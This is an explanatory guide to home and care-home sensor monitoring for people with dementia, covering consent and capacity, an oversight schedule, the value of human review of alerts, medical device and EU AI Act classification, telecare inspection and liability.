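In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires staff to assume that an adult can make a decision unless they establish that she cannot. She lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough, weigh it or communicate a choice. The test applies to one decision at one time, so a diagnosis of dementia alone does not show that she lacks capacity. A resident may understand a switch on the front door but not software that infers an infection from her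 bathroom visits, so staff should ask about each function separately.

If she cannot decide, an attorney she appointed for health and welfare, or a court-appointed deputy, may have authority to decide for her. Otherwise, the person arranging her care decides in her best interests, taking account of her wishes and consulting her family. A daughter has no automatic right to sign for her mother. Scotland has a separate law, and American rules vary by state.

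A resident who can decide for herself may refuse monitoring, even if staff think she is wrong. At Conifer Gardens, the English care home that tried location tags, one resident kept refusing a pressure mat after she injured herself falling out of bed. The managers respected her refusal, and the deputy manager told Hall and colleagues that "people are entitled to make a bad choice".

Agreement given in the early stages of dementia may not reflect what the resident wants two years later. Hall and colleagues faced this problem because most residents in their study could not give written consent. They asked someone who knew each resident, usually a relative, whether the resident might want to take part. They also learned how each resident showed that she was content, and looked for those signs at every meeting.

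A care provider can use the same method. A resident who covers a sensor or unplugs the hub may be refusing to be monitored, so a technician who reconnects the equipment could be overriding her refusal. The fault record needs a category for possible objections, and a care worker should visit before anyone restores the equipment.

The first review of consent should take place about a month after installation. Older people find it hard to foresee what being monitored will be like, according to *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care*, which describes a decision-making tool that people can complete themselves. Recording a resident's preferences early means that anyone who later makes decisions for them has to guess less. Consent could then be reviewed every six months, and also whenever the resident leaves hospital, the provider adds a sensor, or someone new gains access to the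 data.

#### Pausing and removing the system

A resident who has capacity can have the system paused or removed without giving a reason. If she lacks capacity, whoever has legal authority makes the decision. A relative who pays for the system has no right to keep sensors in her home against her wishes. Any care worker should be able to pause a device that is frightening her, and a manager should review the pause the same day.

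Berridge argues that residents need an "opportunity for boundary management", meaning a practical way to control what other people learn about them. A button that pauses recording for two hours while a friend visits would provide this. Responders need to see that the system is paused and when it will restart.

The sensors also record carers. At Heather Grove, another of the English homes, managers fitted bedroom door monitors to check whether night staff were making their rounds, and apparently hid this from the staff at first. Some mistrust remained after the staff found out. A home care provider should tell workers what the sensors show about them and whether managers will use that information, because workers who feel spied on have a reason to disable the equipment.

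### An oversight schedule

Oversight begins with an accurate list of which residents have which sensors. At Sycamore Lane, the third home, managers did not formally note bed sensors in residents' care records, and staff disagreed about which residents had them. In the example service, a named person would be responsible for each task below, with a named deputy.

| Task | When | Named role | Sign of trouble |
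|---|---|---|---|
| Check faults | Daily | Equipment lead | 12 or more new faults, or fewer than 35 alerts |
| Review alerts and response times | Weekly | Response manager | Slowest tenth of responses gets slower; cases closed without contact |
| Call homes that had no alerts | Monthly | Reviewer outside the response team | 5 or more missed events in 100 homes |
| Approve threshold changes | Before each change | Clinical lead and response manager | Alerts differ from the forecast by over a fifth |
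| Approve baseline resets | Before each reset | Care manager who knows the resident | Approver never refuses; large total fall since the first baseline |
| Review consent | After one month, then every six | Care manager | Overdue reviews; repeated unplugging |
| Investigate incidents | Same day | Safety lead | No reported near misses for months |
| Test the supplier exit plan | Twice a year | Contract manager | Records cannot be exported or read |

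The daily limits are based on the service's usual numbers. With five or six new faults a day on average, chance alone would produce 12 or more on about four days a year. More often, a day with that many faults means that something common to many homes, such as a software update, has failed. The service normally sends about 58 alerts a day, so a day with fewer than 35 suggests that alerts are getting lost on the way to the call centre.

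For the monthly check, the reviewer picks 100 homes at random from those with no alerts in the past week and calls to ask whether the resident needed help during that time. At ten minutes a call, this takes about 17 hours. The calls cover 700 days, and a resident needs help on about one in 470 days without an alert, so the reviewer should find one or two missed events. Five or more would occur by chance only about once every four or five years. Fewer than five in a single month is too few to show a trend, but the provider can investigate each missed event and combine the figures over a year.

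A small change to an alert threshold can give staff more alerts to check or leave illness undetected. The response manager should therefore estimate the new number of alerts from recent data before approving a change, then compare the estimate with the actual number after two weeks. The clinical lead should review real events that the new threshold would have missed.

An incident report should record the software version, the threshold, the sensor data and each responder's actions. The safety lead sends it to the maker and, where the law requires, to the regulator. A long period with no near misses recorded across 1,000 homes probably means that staff have stopped reporting them.

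The exit plan has to cover a supplier that closes or withdraws its product, as the maker of the Cosy heating system did. Ringing all 1,000 residents every day, at ten minutes a call, would take 167 staff hours a day, which few services could manage. The plan should therefore list the residents who would need daily contact, perhaps 100 people at about 17 hours a day, and set out how relatives or simple fixed rules would protect the others. The contract should give the provider a readable copy of each baseline and its reset history. Otherwise, a new supplier's system would have to learn its baselines from residents who may already have declined.

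### When human review is a real safeguard

Suppliers often offer human review as protection against software errors, but the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a reviewer's work. When 86% of alerts are false, a reviewer could dismiss every alert without looking and still be right 86% of the time.

Suppose a more careful reviewer examines the example service's 58 daily alerts. She correctly dismisses 80% of the false ones and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones. Responders now receive about 17 alerts, of which 7 are real, so the predictive value rises from 14% to 42%. This spares residents many needless calls and visits, but the system's effective sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%. The reviewer cannot find the events that the software missed, because she sees only alerts.

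Catholic Health World describes a hospital programme that screened alarms on a much larger scale. In six months, technicians at Mercy Virtual in Missouri monitored more than 10 million alarms, an average of 38 a minute, and made about 5,800 calls to wards. Nurses therefore received far fewer alarms, but the figures do not include how many of the other alarms needed a nurse.

Review is more useful if the reviewer has information that the software lacks. She might ring the resident, check a diary of visits or ask the morning carer. If each check takes ten minutes, 58 alerts a day take almost 10 hours. If the budget allows only one hour, she has about a minute for each alert and can do little more than repeat the software's assessment. She also needs the authority to send someone, disable a faulty rule or stop the system without waiting for the supplier.

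Each month, the provider can test the review by adding 20 old alerts that turned out to be real to the queue, without telling the reviewer which they are. A supervisor intercepts the ones she forwards before anyone rings or visits a resident. If she forwards only 14 of the 20, managers should find out whether she needs more time, better information or training.

### Medical device or wellness product

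A monitoring product's legal status depends largely on its intended purpose. Software sold to detect disease usually has to meet medical device rules, while software sold to describe daily activity may fall outside them, even if both use the same sensors.

In the European Union, software is a medical device under Regulation (EU) 2017/745 if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease. Software intended for lifestyle and wellbeing is not a medical device. The maker's instructions and advertising help establish the intended purpose. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale.

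**United Kingdom.** Great Britain uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which come from older European law and define a device similarly to the EU regulation. They place more software in the lowest class, where makers can declare that their own products comply. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has planned to move more software into higher classes, so a buyer should check the current class before signing a contract. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

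In the United States, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is not a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this exclusion in *General Wellness* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January. The guidance also covers low-risk wellness products that might technically be devices, but for which the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements.

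A wellness product may show trends and baselines, and may suggest that an evaluation by a health professional could help. But it must not name a disease, call a reading abnormal, recommend treatment or provide continuing alerts for managing an illness. The FDA considers the product's user interface and functions as well as its advertising. In one of the FDA's examples, software that tells a relative about someone's unhealthy eating is not a medical device.

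The FDA states in the guidance that wellness status does not establish that a product is safe or effective. The agency also does not expect makers of wellness products to follow its rules on reporting injuries and malfunctions, so a care provider that buys such a product should put a reporting duty in the contract.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), signed on 8 July 2026, postponed these duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

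The Act may not cover a simple fixed rule, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A system that learns a baseline is much more likely to count as AI, even if both send the same alert.

#### Regulated products

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside assessment of the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a component can qualify as a safety component either because its maker intends it to prevent or limit harm or because its failure may endanger someone. Failures can include false negatives, such as missed alerts, as well as false positives and drift.

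In the Commission's example, a learning thermostat is not a safety component if its failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills, but it is one if a failure could endanger health. According to a footnote, the answer for thermostats and smart door locks may depend on foreseeable use by vulnerable people. A thermostat for frail residents could therefore be a safety component even if the same technology in an office is not.

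The second condition will exclude many home products. Makers of equipment regulated only by the EU's radio rules can usually check for themselves that it meets the safety requirements, so a basic set of wireless sensors would probably not be high-risk by this route. Infection-detection software in medical device class IIa would be high-risk, because a notified body must assess it.

#### Listed uses

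The Act also lists uses that can be high-risk regardless of the product. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft, this group includes systems that infer a patient's health from signals such as gait. A home system that uses a resident's walking speed to check for illness could therefore be subject to the earlier date, December 2027.

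Another listed use is deciding who qualifies for essential public services, so software could be high-risk if an EU council used it to assess monitoring data and decide whether to cut a resident's care hours. Emergency triage, meaning deciding which patients need help first, is also listed. A call centre that uses AI to rank alerts should check whether this category covers its software.

The classification guidelines are still a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. Authorities are likely to start from the final version even though it will not be law, so a maker that takes a different view should record its reasons.

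#### Duties for the care provider

For high-risk systems, the Act requires makers to manage risks, keep technical records and design the product so that people can oversee it. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

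The oversight schedule would meet many of these needs, although it does not replace legal advice. A provider has good reason to start before 2027, because residents already face the same risks. Six months of logs is too short a record to reveal a slow decline, so the provider should keep a summary of each baseline, alert and reset for longer, as far as data protection law allows.

### A product sold for "peace of mind"

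Suppose a company sells the six sensors to families as "peace of mind". Its software learns a resident's routine, and an update adds a model trained on confirmed urinary infections. One night, Ann gets up five times instead of her usual two. The company could send her daughter any of three messages.

| Message | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann got up five times; she usually gets up twice." | Probably outside medical device rules | Probably not a medical device |
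| "Ann had an abnormal night. A health professional may be able to help." | Doubtful, because it calls the result abnormal | Doubtful, depends on the stated purpose |
| "Possible urinary infection. Ask for a urine test." | Outside the wellness policy, likely a medical device | Medical device, probably class IIa or higher |

Promising "peace of mind" does not by itself determine how a product is regulated. The FDA's list of general wellness uses includes sleep, fitness and stress, but a daughter's reassurance about her mother is not clearly any of these. A product without a medical purpose might be an ordinary consumer product. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns that the revised policy contains ambiguities that may be hard to resolve in practice.

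Replacing the third message with the first may change the product's legal status, but it does not make the software more accurate. It also makes the alert less useful, because the daughter is no longer told to ask for a test. She has to interpret the five trips herself, although the company's model has already linked them to an infection.

The company's best argument is that it reports only activity and leaves medical judgement to others. This argument is strong if the software only counts trips, but much weaker if the company has trained a model on infection results and uses its score to decide when to send the message. The product is then screening for a disease, however the message is worded. A regulator might not discover this from the app alone, so a buyer should ask in writing which conditions the model was trained to detect and whether the maker has declared the product a medical device.

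A care provider can also change a product's purpose. If it buys a general activity monitor and tells staff to treat restless nights as a test for infection, it may take on some of the maker's duties under EU law. Before doing this, it should ask the maker to approve the new use, though the maker may refuse.

### Telecare standards and care inspection

Medical device and AI rules apply mainly to the product, but a resident also depends on the people who answer alerts. In the UK, the Quality Standards Framework covers telecare services, and independent auditors certify providers against it. Certification is voluntary, though a council can require it in a contract. The Department of Health and Social Care's telecare guidelines, which set resilience requirements, give English councils further terms to include in their contracts. A call centre's certificate is little evidence that the learned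 baseline detects illness, so a buyer needs evidence for both the call centre and the baseline.

In England, the Care Quality Commission inspects organisations that provide personal care, such as help with washing and dressing. A company that only relays alerts generally does not have to register. A home care agency that uses the same alerts must register because it provides personal care, and the commission's inspectors can ask how it obtains consent and manages risk. The consent reviews, fault log and monthly calls would give them evidence. An agency with a register like Sycamore Lane's could not show them who was being monitored.

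### Responsibility between maker, provider and family

The Dutch municipality of Breda paid for monitoring in the homes of vulnerable older people, according to *A Multiple Stakeholder Perspective on the Drivers and Barriers*. The software created a baseline after two weeks, and relatives followed the resident's activity, received the alerts and had to respond to them. If an alert failed in such a scheme, the municipality, the technology supplier and the relatives could each reasonably blame one of the others.

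In general, the maker is responsible for the product's design and the claims it makes about the product. The care provider is responsible for choosing a suitable system, setting thresholds, repairing faults and having staff to respond to alerts. Unpaid relatives usually have fewer legal duties, but may have more if they hold power of attorney. Courts apply these principles differently from country to country.

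A single missed infection can involve the maker, the provider and the family. Suppose the maker advertised a sensitivity of 80% after testing only people whom clinicians already suspected of being ill. The provider then raised the alert threshold because it was short of staff, and the resident's son muted his phone. The records should show what the maker claimed, who approved the threshold and whether the son had agreed to respond. If he never accepted that role, the provider should not have included him in the escalation chain.

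EU law is about to make claims against makers easier. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. A court can consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. An injured person does not have to prove negligence by the maker, but must still prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. The directive eases this burden somewhat where technical evidence is hard to obtain. In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability without negligence, but it is less certain to cover stand-alone software.

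### The case for lighter rules and for stricter ones

Supporters of lighter rules can point out that motion sensors do not pierce the skin or give treatment, and that many residents would otherwise have no monitoring. A small maker may raise prices to cover the cost of an outside assessment, or stay out of the market to avoid paying for one. Strict rules also give makers a reason to send vague messages about "activity" when they could warn of an infection.

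Overlapping laws add to the cost of compliance. EU lawmakers moved machinery, including AI inside machines, towards its own sector's rules because applying the machinery law and the AI Act together might create overlaps (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Makers of home monitoring systems could argue for similar treatment.

One argument for stricter rules is that many residents cannot judge the product, notice a fault or complain. Even if the sensor is physically harmless, a family that trusts it may stop visiting. A company can also avoid some rules by choosing its wording carefully, even though relatives may rely on the product in the same way. And if makers of wellness products do not have to report failures, a regulator may not learn of a dangerous fault until several families have separately experienced it.

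Much of the disagreement depends on what people do with the alerts. Light rules are reasonable for a simple activity display that supplements daily visits. A system that screens for illness or replaces visits should have an outside assessment, because its errors can delay care. For both kinds of system, makers and providers could publish yearly counts of alerts, known missed events and serious faults. This would cost far less than a full assessment and give buyers figures they now have to request from each supplier.
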